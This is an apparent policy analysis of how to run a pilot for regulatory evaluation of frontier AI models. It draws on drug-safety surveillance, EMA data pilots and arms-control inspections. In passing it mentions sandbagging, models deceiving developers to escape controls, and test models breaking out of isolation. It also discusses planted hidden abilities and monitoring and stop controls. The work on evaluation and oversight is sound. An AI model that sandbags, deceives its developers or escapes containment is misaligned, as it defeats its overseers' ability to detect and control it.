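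Secure enclaves similarly keep a model secret from its evaluator and the test secret from the model's developer. The warhead box has the advantage of being simple enough for inspectors to take apart. Its designers also had an easier question to answer, because they could agree on a measurable property of plutonium.

### Where the comparisons fail

A national trend drawn from a shared database of 44 airlines need not reveal which airline had a problem. There are only about five leading American AI developers, so removing names from a finding would protect almost none of them, particularly if the finding mentioned a model's size or release date. An AI access pilot therefore needs rules for results that everyone can trace to one company.

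The FAA and the airlines also agreed on which flight events were dangerous. A steep descent close to the ground is dangerous on any airliner, and an airline that ignores the danger can lose passengers, aircraft and money. A developer may lose little when a criminal misuses its model against someone else, and testing doesn't cut its operating costs the way flight data can cut an airline's fuel use. Developers therefore have less reason than airlines to share unfavourable data voluntarily.

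Facebook mainly needed to protect information about its users, and it could add noise to the data because researchers studied averages over millions of links. An AI test often produces a single score for one model. Adding random noise to that score would make it less reliable without hiding the weights, and could push it across the threshold for regulatory action. Differential privacy could still protect people whose conversations appear in a developer's records. Article 40 mainly gives researchers data that platforms already have, whereas a model evaluator has to create new evidence and may need the developer to keep a particular version running.

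Chemical inspectors have a list of banned or controlled chemicals, which may leave traces even in a cleaned factory. AI inspectors would have no agreed list of forbidden model abilities, and a developer can delete a model or a log in seconds. A random visit to a developer's offices would be much less likely to turn up evidence, unless the developer had already been required to keep secure records.

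The biggest difference is that people can copy software. An inspector might memorise part of a factory's layout, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model. Covering a few parts of the system doesn't protect it if the evaluator can download the rest. The developer can also move a copy to another data centre before an inspection, whereas nobody could move a chemical plant in 108 hours.

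Being able to copy a model also makes testing easier. A developer can set aside an exact copy for the evaluators and continue using the original, whereas inspectors have to work around a factory's production, and taking apart a warhead destroys it. Evaluators can also repeat a disputed test months later on the same version, provided the developer has agreed to keep it.

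## What have pilots in health regulation shown about agreed methods?

Drug regulators often need answers from data that others hold. Insurers and hospitals have the records that show whether a drug is harming patients, and drug companies have the results of their own trials. American and European authorities have run several pilots to find out how to analyze this data accurately and in ways the holders accept.

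### Sending the question to the data

In 2007 Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, to build a system for monitoring drugs already on sale. The system had to cover 25 million patients by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008 and began with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, which the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute ran from 2009.

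Insurers keep their records in different ways, so a program written for one insurer's database would fail on another's. Mini-Sentinel solved this with a common data model, a set of tables with fixed names and definitions. *Learning to Share Health Care Data* lists what the tables cover: insurance enrolment, demographics, use of care, prescriptions, laboratory results, vital signs and deaths. Each insurer converted a copy of its records into this format and kept the copy on its own computers.

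A question about a drug then went through five steps:

1. FDA asked, for example, whether a new blood thinner caused more bleeding than an older one.
2. The operations centre at Harvard Pilgrim wrote a program that defined who counted as a new user, what counted as a bleed and how long to follow each patient.
3. Each data holder downloaded the program, ran it on its own copy and checked the output.
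4. The data holder sent back totals and kept the patients' records.
5. The centre combined the totals.

Totals are enough for many calculations. If one insurer reports 30 bleeds among 10,000 users and another reports 10 among 10,000, the combined rate is 0.2%, exactly what the pooled records would give. Sentinel's researchers later did the same for regression, which estimates a drug's effect while allowing for differences such as age. In the simplest kind of regression, the estimated effects are

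*β* = (Σ *X*ₖᵀ*X*ₖ)⁻¹ × Σ *X*ₖᵀ*y*ₖ

where *X*ₖ is data holder *k*'s table of patient characteristics, *y*ₖ is its list of outcomes, and Σ means adding up over all the holders. Each holder sends only its own two products. With ten characteristics, these contain 110 numbers whether the holder has a thousand patients or ten million. More complicated regressions need several rounds of messages. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* tested the method on a real network because human error, mismatched software versions and firewalls can spoil a calculation that is correct on paper.

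The pilot's database covered more than 178 million people by July 2014, according to *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*, a study in which 15 data holders ran the same program and returned summaries. The FDA turned the pilot into the full Sentinel System between September 2014 and February 2016. *Integrating Real-World Evidence in the Regulatory Decision-Making Process* reports that the later system covers more than 300 million people, though someone who changes insurers may be counted twice.

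An AI regulator could use this design for developers' records, for example to find out how often each company's filters block questions about weapons. The regulator would write one program, and each developer would run it where the records are stored and return the totals.

The developers would first have to define "blocked" the same way. *The impact of standardizing the definition of visits* examined two American insurance databases and found that their original records defined hospital admissions differently. Converting both to one format would not have removed the difference, because each data holder could choose its own conversion rules. *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, which ran one drug-safety question on five databases, therefore overstates the benefit of a shared format when it says the format eliminates variability in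 definitions. Sentinel's operations centre routinely checks the converted data, according to *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis*. An AI regulator could send every developer the same 200 sample conversations and compare the labels they assign.

A program can give the wrong impression even when everyone runs it correctly. In November 2012, FDA used Mini-Sentinel to investigate reports of bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner, and announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher among its new users than among new users of warfarin, the older drug. In May 2014, FDA reported that a study of more than 134,000 older patients had found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines. FDA explained that the second study had a larger, older population and a more sophisticated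 analysis. The first had not adjusted for differences between the patients who got each drug.

### The same drug, opposite answers

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a public-private partnership founded in 2008, tried to measure how often such methods go wrong. Its researchers tested the methods on 53 pairs of a drug and a medical problem for which they believed they already knew whether the drug caused the problem. The drug was known to cause the problem in nine pairs and thought not to in the other 44.

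In *Empirical assessment of methods for risk identification in healthcare data*, Patrick Ryan and colleagues (2012) applied eight methods to ten databases covering more than 130 million people. Every method raised statistically significant alarms for more than 18% of the harmless drug-outcome pairs, although a result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one so extreme less than 5% of the time. Fewer than 38% of the alarms were genuine.

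In *Evaluating the Impact of Database Heterogeneity on Observational Study Results* (2013), David Madigan and colleagues then asked how much results depended on the database. For each of two common study designs, they kept the design the same and ran each of the 53 questions on the ten databases. A cohort study compares people who take the drug with people who don't, while a self-controlled case series compares each patient's time on the drug with the same patient's time off it.

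| Results across the ten databases | Cohort study | Self-controlled case series |
|---|---|---|
| Ranged from a significant decrease in risk to a significant increase | 11 of 53 pairs (21%) | 19 of 53 pairs (36%) |
| Agreed on both direction and significance | 9 of 53 pairs (17%) | 5 of 53 pairs (9%) |

Opposite results across databases were more common than full agreement. For at least a fifth of the pairs, a researcher could have truthfully reported either that the drug protected patients or that it harmed them, depending only on which database they chose.

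A study's design can change its result even when the database is the same. In 2010 two teams used the same British database of general practice records to study whether bisphosphonates, a group of bone drugs, cause cancer of the oesophagus. Chris Cardwell and colleagues found no significant increase in risk, while Jane Green and colleagues found a 30% increase. The teams had selected and followed patients differently, and both had defensible reasons for their choices.

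These results strongly support fixing the method before anyone sees the data, as an evaluation protocol does for an AI test. But if a protocol specifies a poor database, everyone who follows it will get the wrong answer.

OMOP addressed this by trying each method on questions with known answers. A regulator could do the same before testing a frontier model. It would take small models with and without a certain ability, as Taylor and colleagues did for sandbagging, and run the whole protocol on them without telling the evaluators which is which. The false alarm rate matters a great deal. Suppose one model in ten has the ability, and the test catches all of these but also flags 18% of the others. Among 100 models, it would flag ten correctly and about 16 wrongly, so most of its alarms would be false.

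The regulator could also run the test with two different sets of software tools and decide beforehand what to do if the scores differ. Averaging them would usually be a mistake. *Systems and precision medicine approaches to diabetes heterogeneity* warns against simply pooling results from very different medical databases. Averaging AI scores has the further problem that a criminal will use whichever tools work better, so a regulator worried about misuse should normally act on the higher score.

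Some epidemiologists objected that OMOP had applied standard designs mechanically, whereas an expert would have adapted the design to each drug. The objection is fair, and a tailored study might well have done better. But experts can tailor the same study differently, as happened with the bone-drug studies.

More generally, Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg (2015) wrote in *Electronic Health Data for Postmarket Surveillance* that when a study of health records found no risk, there was no accepted standard for judging whether the drug was safe or the study was incapable of detecting the harm. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with a low score, which could mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test can't detect it. Tests with known answers help here too, because a protocol that misses an ability the regulator has planted can't show that a model lacks it.

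### What Europe's medicines agency learned from patient records

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the EU. For years companies sent it trial results as summaries, or as individual patient data in PDF listings. *EMA's Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* describes this as hindering analysis. Regulators in the United States, Japan and China already required the data in a form that software could read. In September 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could choose to include such data in their applications.

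A summary might give the average benefit for everyone in a trial. To find out whether the benefit held for patients over 75, or whether it held when the analysis handled dropouts differently, an assessor had to wait for the company to do the calculation. With the patients' records, the assessor could do it directly. Assessors also used the records to choose hospitals for inspection. *EMA's Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report covering the period up to December 2023, says that analysis of the records revealed things the summaries had not, and answered some questions that assessors would otherwise have had to put to the company.

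*EMA's Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025) describes the pilot's terms. EMA and the company agree beforehand on which data the company will send, and around the time of the application the company's experts explain the files to EMA's analysts. The assessors then choose their analyses without consulting the company. They tell it the method and the results, and it can respond. Once a company confirms that it will take part with a particular application, it can withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances.

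EMA and the companies agreed in advance on the data but not on the analysis. This was less risky than it would be in a scored AI test, because a drug trial already has a plan, written before the results, for deciding whether the drug works. The assessors' extra calculations mostly led to questions. *EMA's Clinical study data pilot* (Psarelli, 2024) quotes one company that appreciated EMA's detailed explanation of which analyses it had run, how and why. Another company complained that nobody had confirmed before the submission whether its files were adequate.

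An AI pilot could treat its follow-up days the same way, provided the evaluators gave the developer enough detail to repeat the work. The ban on withdrawal is also worth copying, because a developer has the most reason to leave when early results look bad.

Confidentiality kept at least one company out of EMA's raw data pilot. Anyone in the EU can ask EMA for documents. Under the pilot's guidance (EMA, 2024), EMA refuses such requests while it is still assessing the application. Afterwards it consults the company, which has five working days to justify any redactions, and removes personal data before releasing anything. By December 2023, EMA had screened 36 applications and included five. *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (Rueckbeil, 2024) lists one company's need for a waiver from the access rules among the reasons for excluding the others. One of the five later dropped out because the company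 had postponed its application.

### The cost, and a decision made early

In December 2023, EMA surveyed the assessors, inspectors and companies that had taken part in the pilot, and received 47 of the 74 responses it requested. Of those who answered about assessing medicines, 83% thought having the data was valuable in at least one of several areas. The figure for choosing inspection sites was 93%.

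These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. Everyone involved had volunteered, and seeing value in "at least one" area is an easy standard to meet. EMA also had no comparable group of applications assessed without the records, so it couldn't say how many questions or days the records had saved.

It published no staff hours or costs either. The interim report says only that the extra work showed no sign of impairing assessments, and that the national agencies needed more people skilled in statistics, programming, and modelling how the body processes a drug. It also warns that an outside contractor can be less flexible if the contract fixes the timetable and tasks in advance.

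Taking part in the pilot was probably easy for companies because the FDA had already required them to do the work. A Genentech employee said on a panel moderated by Busa that the pilot had created no extra work for the company's data team, which reused a package it had built for the FDA. Another company stayed out because its package needed updating after being submitted to a different regulator. AI developers have no such package to reuse, so the first regulator to ask for one should expect complaints about the work involved.

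The most useful criticism came from the regulators' own statisticians, who thought assessors shouldn't run such analyses routinely (Klinglmueller, 2024, *Clinical study data pilot*). They worried that assessors might not stay neutral while exploring the data, and that work might shift to them from the companies. They also pointed out that the questions assessors can settle with the data may not be the ones holding up an approval. An AI regulator with deep access could likewise end up doing tests that the developer should have done and paid for.

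EMA extended the pilot, and *EMA's Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) counts thirteen applications by December 2025. The two officials who lead the group call the pilot successful. According to *EMA's Final Minutes* (2026), the pilot will run until the end of this year and then become part of the work on the EU's new pharmaceutical law. That law will require electronic trial data with most first applications to EMA.

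But the European Commission had proposed that requirement in April 2023, eight months before the survey. In *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, published in June 2025, Psarelli (2025) still expected a follow-up report on the pilot at the end of 2026 and the law to take effect in 2028 or later. The pilot was therefore more useful for learning how EMA should handle the data than for deciding whether EMA should receive them. That is a good use of a pilot, but whoever runs an AI pilot should tell participating developers if the same is true of theirs. Otherwise, developers will reasonably feel cheated when the trial becomes a rule regardless of the results.

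### Judging the company instead of the product

Software changes much faster than drugs do, and requiring a new review for every change can delay repairs. In July 2017 the FDA started the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could assess the company that makes medical software and then review each product more lightly. An AI regulator may find the idea tempting because AI models also change quickly.

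Nine organisations took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. There were only nine because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The final report, *FDA's The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), says this limit was one reason the pilot had few products to study. An American pilot with the five leading AI developers would stay under the limit, but one that also covered smaller companies might not.

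FDA staff visited companies or met them remotely for what they called excellence appraisals. They looked at twelve areas, including leadership, risk management, testing and the handling of changes. They also collected the measures that companies used to track their own work, such as complaints, defects and reversed updates, and sorted the resulting 250 measures into nine categories.

The FDA set no criteria in advance for the first appraisals because it didn't want to constrain the design too early. The results were too vague to support a regulatory decision, and the FDA concluded that it would have to define beforehand what it was assessing if it ever used appraisals routinely. In its 2020 update, three years into the pilot, the FDA was still working with companies to define the data it needed.

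The FDA also tried giving its product reviewers an appraisal summary in place of some of the usual paperwork. A bare statement that the company had passed was workable, and so was a full report. A medium-length summary worked worst because it left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who hadn't seen an appraisal. If an AI regulator relies on an institute to do its testing, a three-page digest of the findings may likewise be less useful to its decision-makers than a clear verdict or the complete file.

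The FDA planned to compare its normal review of real applications with a mock review of the same applications based on the appraisal. It could formally apply the new approach only through a legal route for new kinds of device. Any conditions it set there would also bind later makers of similar devices, including those that had never joined the pilot. It also couldn't demand extra information from the nine participants. In September 2022 it ended the pilot, said the approach was not practical under its existing powers, and asked for new legislation.

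Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith had raised the legal problem in October 2018, when they questioned whether the FDA had the authority for such a programme and how it would measure excellence. From the industry's side, a lawyer told RAPS after the pilot ended that the FDA seemed to want a manufacturing-quality rule for digital health "on steroids", with more power to demand data about products already on sale. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, Jones (2022) complained that the final report contained no key findings.

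Jones is too harsh, since finding out that a plan needs a new law is useful. But even with a new law, the FDA would have had to find out which of the 250 measures predict safer software, and the report offers little evidence on that. It does conclude that an appraisal can't replace a review of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all devices of moderate risk. This should discourage anyone from certifying an AI developer and then approving its models without reviewing each one, because a company with excellent practices can still train a model with an ability it didn't expect.

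An AI regulator can avoid the legal trouble by having its lawyers determine before the pilot starts whether it may act on the results and whether doing so would bind companies that didn't take part.

### Lessons that need a stable product

A tablet of warfarin has the same active ingredient it had decades ago, so researchers can add each year's patients to the earlier data and slowly get a more precise answer. The FDA could correct its first impression of dabigatran after 18 months because the drug hadn't changed. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. An AI regulator can reuse the software that collects the data, but it can't assume that results for one model apply to its successor.

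Sentinel also depends on someone recording the harm. When a patient is treated for bleeding, the hospital's bill includes a code for it, but there is no such code for a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan. Sentinel can study only drugs that people are already taking, so it has no equivalent of a test before release.

Rare and severe harms are even harder to measure. If nobody has observed an event in *n* independent cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If a developer checks a million randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious help with a weapon, the real rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. The developer would also have to be sure that its reviewers recognised such help.

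OMOP could list nine drugs' harmful effects because patients had already suffered them. AI evaluators have no comparable record, but a developer can train a copy of a model to have or hide a particular ability, test the copy, and delete it. Medicine can't do the same because nobody may give people a dangerous drug just to check a monitoring system. The copies are useful only while they resemble the models under test, so the regulator would have to pay for new ones with each generation of models.

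## Must confidentiality and methods be settled before a pilot starts?

Earlier pilots in other fields give mixed evidence on whether an AI pilot should wait until the parties have agreed on everything. Two cases suggest that it should. The FDA started its Precertification pilot without criteria and got results too vague to use. Social Science One started before anyone had settled whether Facebook could lawfully share the data, and lost more than a year. However, the FAA began its flight-data demonstration on the basis of a letter, six years before it had a binding rule, and the programme still grew.

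### Settling both first

Nobody can undo a leak, and a developer that thinks one score was unfair may refuse the next test. Developers also have a recent reason to worry about outsiders. According to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The newsletter also rates the leading developers' security as roughly good enough against criminal gangs and insiders, but not against states. A state that wanted the weights might therefore not need to go through an evaluator, which weakens the case for blaming evaluators for leaks.

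At a hearing on AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce argued for settling methods first. Its witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Participants at RUSI's event in May 2026 also put a shared framework ahead of a definitive regulatory model. However, a pilot could help build that framework, and it is not itself a definitive model.

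Some rules look complete until people use them, so delaying a pilot to settle them may not expose their flaws. NIST defined safe and unsafe behaviour before its ARIA tests, but its graders still often couldn't tell the two apart, a problem that another year of drafting might not have revealed.

### Settling a minimum and learning the rest

Hurel and colleagues lean towards learning by trial. They want evaluators and developers to record which threats occur and which safeguards work, then revise the Access–Risk Matrix. They also describe current decisions about access as "ad hoc", so an imperfect pilot wouldn't replace a system that works well.

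Learning by trial worked for the negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty, who had the results of practice inspections before they finished the rules. It also worked for the enclave trials, which used harmless stand-ins for secrets in 2024 and real secrets in 2026. It went badly in Anthropic's hacking tests, where nobody noticed the open internet connection until models had broken into other organisations. The minimum to settle before a pilot starts therefore has to include protection for outsiders, who never agreed to take part.

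### Getting legal power first

If a regulator won't test a model until it and the developer agree on confidentiality and methods, the developer can block testing by refusing to agree. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, come close to this position. They examined six developers' arrangements for outside researchers and found that the companies acted as gatekeepers, which let them favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. They proposed that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. However, they studied access for academic and public-interest research, and they didn't argue that a regulator should get its powers before it has a method.

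Illinois's July 2026 law requires annual audits of large developers from January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the time before audits begin as a period for building auditing expertise. A fixed date gives everyone a reason to finish the auditing standards, because the audits will begin whether or not the standards are good.

But a legal power doesn't make a bad test valid, and it may go unused. The European Commission had announced no model evaluation by December, four months after its powers took effect, and no country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years.

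Which side is right depends largely on whether the developer wants the pilot to succeed. An extra month of negotiation does little harm if the developer is willing, but an unwilling developer can use every open question to delay the pilot by another month. A regulator often can't tell which kind of developer it is facing, so it needs a short list of terms that must be settled before the pilot starts, a start date, and a default rule for everything else.

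Hurel and colleagues put a related warning first among their recommendations: "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". They add that assessments should proceed without "unnecessary barriers", so someone must decide which barriers are necessary. A developer that objects on security grounds should have to name the harm, identify the access that would cause it, and offer another way to answer the same question. If it can't, the test should go ahead. If a sound objection delays the test, the model's release should wait too.

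### What can't be repaired afterwards

Three failures justify holding up a pilot until the safeguards are ready:

| Failure | Why a later remedy is inadequate | What has to work on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The thief keeps a working model, which can stay dangerous after newer ones replace it | No way to download the model; named users; logins that someone has tried to break |
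| Exposed questions | New questions cost money and can't rescue the affected scores | Limits on who reads test traffic; a reserve of unused questions |
| Harm to outsiders | The victims didn't accept the risk, and compensation may not restore what they lost | Isolation that someone has checked; live monitoring; a control that ends the run; insurance |

The names of employees who speak to evaluators in confidence need the same protection, because once a manager learns a name, the disclosure can't be undone.

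The parties can revise most other things after the pilot starts. They can write new tasks for the next round or change the report's format if readers find it confusing. They can also deepen access later, and there is good reason to start with less, because they can't make an evaluator forget what deeper access has revealed.

The parties can revise scoring rules only between rounds. They therefore need a complete protocol for each round before it begins, but they don't need the last round's protocol when they sign the agreement.

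### An illustrative pilot in four stages

The following design is an illustration based on the lessons of earlier tests and pilots. No regulator has adopted it.

| Stage | Confidentiality terms | Methods agreed beforehand | Success | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal with a public model | Marked dummy files stand in for both sides' secrets, and every clause applies to them | The full protocol, tried on 50 copies of the model, ten with a planted ability | Evaluators find all ten, raise at most three false alarms, and no dummy file leaks | Traffic leaves the isolated network |
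| 2. Black-box tests of a released model | A ban on logging; replaceable questions; no internal documents | Tasks, runs, scoring and trigger; the developer objects before the result | The score arrives within 20 working days and the developer raises no objection it could have raised earlier | The developer's staff read the questions, or the model changes without notice |
| 3. Tests of an unreleased model with safeguards removed | Named testers on controlled machines; urgent warnings go to the developer and the authorities together | As in stage 2, plus the effort allowed, isolation checks, and fine-tuning if the score is reassuring | The finding arrives in time to affect the release, and the regulator follows the trigger | A run contacts an outside system unexpectedly, or someone steals a login |
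| 4. Supervised work on internals | On the developer's premises; only checked notes leave; a limit on moving to a rival | One or two written claims; approved analysis code; a trial on a copy with a known hidden behaviour | The work settles a claim that stage 3 left open | Someone tries to copy the weights, or the tools fail on the prepared copy |

With these numbers, a poor test is unlikely to pass the rehearsal. If the copies behave independently, a test that catches only 70% of planted abilities has about a 3% chance of finding all ten. One that wrongly flags 18% of clean copies has about a 5% chance of raising three or fewer false alarms. A good test can also fail. One that catches 95% of planted abilities will miss at least one of the ten about 40% of the time. A failed rehearsal should lead to repairs and a second attempt with fresh copies.

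The rehearsal should also include a mock adverse finding. The evaluators report a serious danger, the developer disputes it, and the regulator's officials write the decision they would have to publish. This lets the parties practice handling their hardest disagreement before a real product is at stake.

Stage 2 is safer for the developer because customers can already use the model, but the result comes too late to affect its release. The pilot becomes much more useful in stage 3. The Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deploying it, so admitting evaluators at that stage wouldn't by itself trigger the duties that come with a release.

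Stage 4 may well fail, because white-box tools often didn't help in AuditBench. If they also didn't help in a pilot on a frontier model, that would be a good reason to drop white-box access and avoid its risk.

Experienced testers could move through the early stages quickly. AISI and its American counterpart have already tested models with reduced safeguards, so they know how to run a black-box test. They would still need to rehearse containment, which failed in AISI's own test in July, and the process for getting from a finding to a decision.

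At two months a stage, the pilot would last eight months, and the developer might replace its model before the end. The agreement should therefore cover the developer's successive models and set a date for each stage. The next stage would start on its date unless one of the stop conditions had occurred or the safeguards against irreparable harm weren't ready. If the parties still disagreed about something they could revise later, the regulator's draft would apply for that round. A regulator with legal powers could enforce these terms, but an institute without them could only announce that the developer had missed the date.

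### Who should run it?

A regulator can set deadlines and act on the result, but it may be short of testers, like the EU's AI Office. A government AI institute is more likely to have the testing skills. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* adds that institutes can draw on national security information, which a private firm designing a test for weapons risks would usually lack. However, an institute without legal powers can lose access to models whenever a developer or another government objects.

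Intelligence agencies are a poor choice to evaluate models, because an agency with its own use for a hacking tool would have trouble persuading developers that it only wanted to test it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes a government's claim to see a model before anyone else from the access that independent evaluators need to provide assurance.

Private auditors will soon have a larger role in the United States. An Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may limit note-taking and copying.

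These confidentiality terms are sensible, but the audit has a different purpose from a pilot. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on its safety framework, a document the developer writes itself. The law provides for access to "materials" but doesn't expressly require anyone to test a model. A company with undemanding safety thresholds could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model.

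State officials also see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles them to the full one. The Senate text exempts full reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so its drafters expected officials to receive some. A regulator should settle whether it will receive the full report before starting a pilot.

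California's approach is voluntary for developers. Under the law described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers may choose to hire a designated organization because, if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit that met a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

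CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a companion law that sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, which is a much weaker protection.

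Illinois's first audits could therefore begin just as California's criteria come due, and a year before its register must open. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill would license such auditors, while Virginia is still studying whether to have them.

A pilot would work best if an institute ran the tests, the regulator set the trigger and made the decision, and a private auditor checked whether everyone had kept to the agreement. Auditors are well suited to that job because it mostly involves comparing conduct with a written document. The auditor could also publish any disagreement between the institute and the regulator.

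### Staff and cost

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the industry. A pilot would compete for the same qualified people.

A regulator has no published costs from either EMA's pilot or the 2026 enclave trial on which to base a budget. As a rough estimate, if the four stages needed four people for 10 days, four for 20, eight for 20 and five for 30, the work would take 430 person-days and cost $645,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day. That is about 6% of the American institute's reported $10 million budget, excluding computing, lawyers, insurance and work on new questions.

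Comparing the model with humans could nearly double the labour. If one analyst tries each of 400 tasks for up to eight hours, the comparison takes up to 400 working days. Using 100 of the tasks would cut the maximum to 100 days, but the limit for the model to meet would be less precise.

The developer shouldn't pay the evaluators directly, even if the payment can't depend on the result, because evaluators may hope for another contract. Latham & Watkins notes that Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. A regulator could fund a pilot similarly, by charging every large developer, and choose the evaluators itself.

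### Volunteers and adverse findings

Developers with good safeguards have the most reason to volunteer. Suppose two of five developers have poor safeguards and both decline. The pilot would test only the other three, and the regulator might conclude that the whole industry had good safeguards. If the regulator could instead pick two of the five at random, it would have a 70% chance of including at least one developer with poor safeguards. A government that depends on volunteers can at least publish whom it asked and who refused. It should also choose which model to test, so that a willing developer can't offer its most harmless one.

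An adverse finding creates a similar problem if it hurts only the company that took part. A developer that has to delay its release while an untested rival keeps selling a comparable model will regret volunteering, and other developers will notice. The regulator should test the rival's model as soon as it can rather than withhold the finding, which would protect the volunteer but harm the public.

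The regulator also can't assume that other laws will require anyone to report the finding to the authorities. Under the Illinois text, a model's deception of its developer to escape controls can be a reportable incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The pilot agreement therefore needs its own duty to report.

A pilot that produces an adverse finding is better judged by whether the finding survived a challenge, whether it arrived in time, and whether the developer fixed the problem. The finding itself shouldn't count as a failure of the pilot. If the model proves harmless, the regulator should report that the pilot was never tested by a real dispute.

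### Ending the pilot

The agreement should set an end date and name who will decide what happens next. That shouldn't be the team that ran the tests, since its members may want the project to continue. The decision-maker could make the arrangement permanent, change it, limit it to the stages that worked, or drop it. To inform that choice, the public report should give the cost, the days lost to disputes, any leaks or accidents, and how often deeper access changed a conclusion.

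Access has to end properly as well. Hurel and colleagues recommend using termination checklists and searching for dormant evaluation accounts, which an attacker could use months later.

If the decision is late, the developer could use the gap to release a model that nobody has tested. To prevent this, the existing terms could stay in force for up to six months, with new logins for evaluators who still need them.
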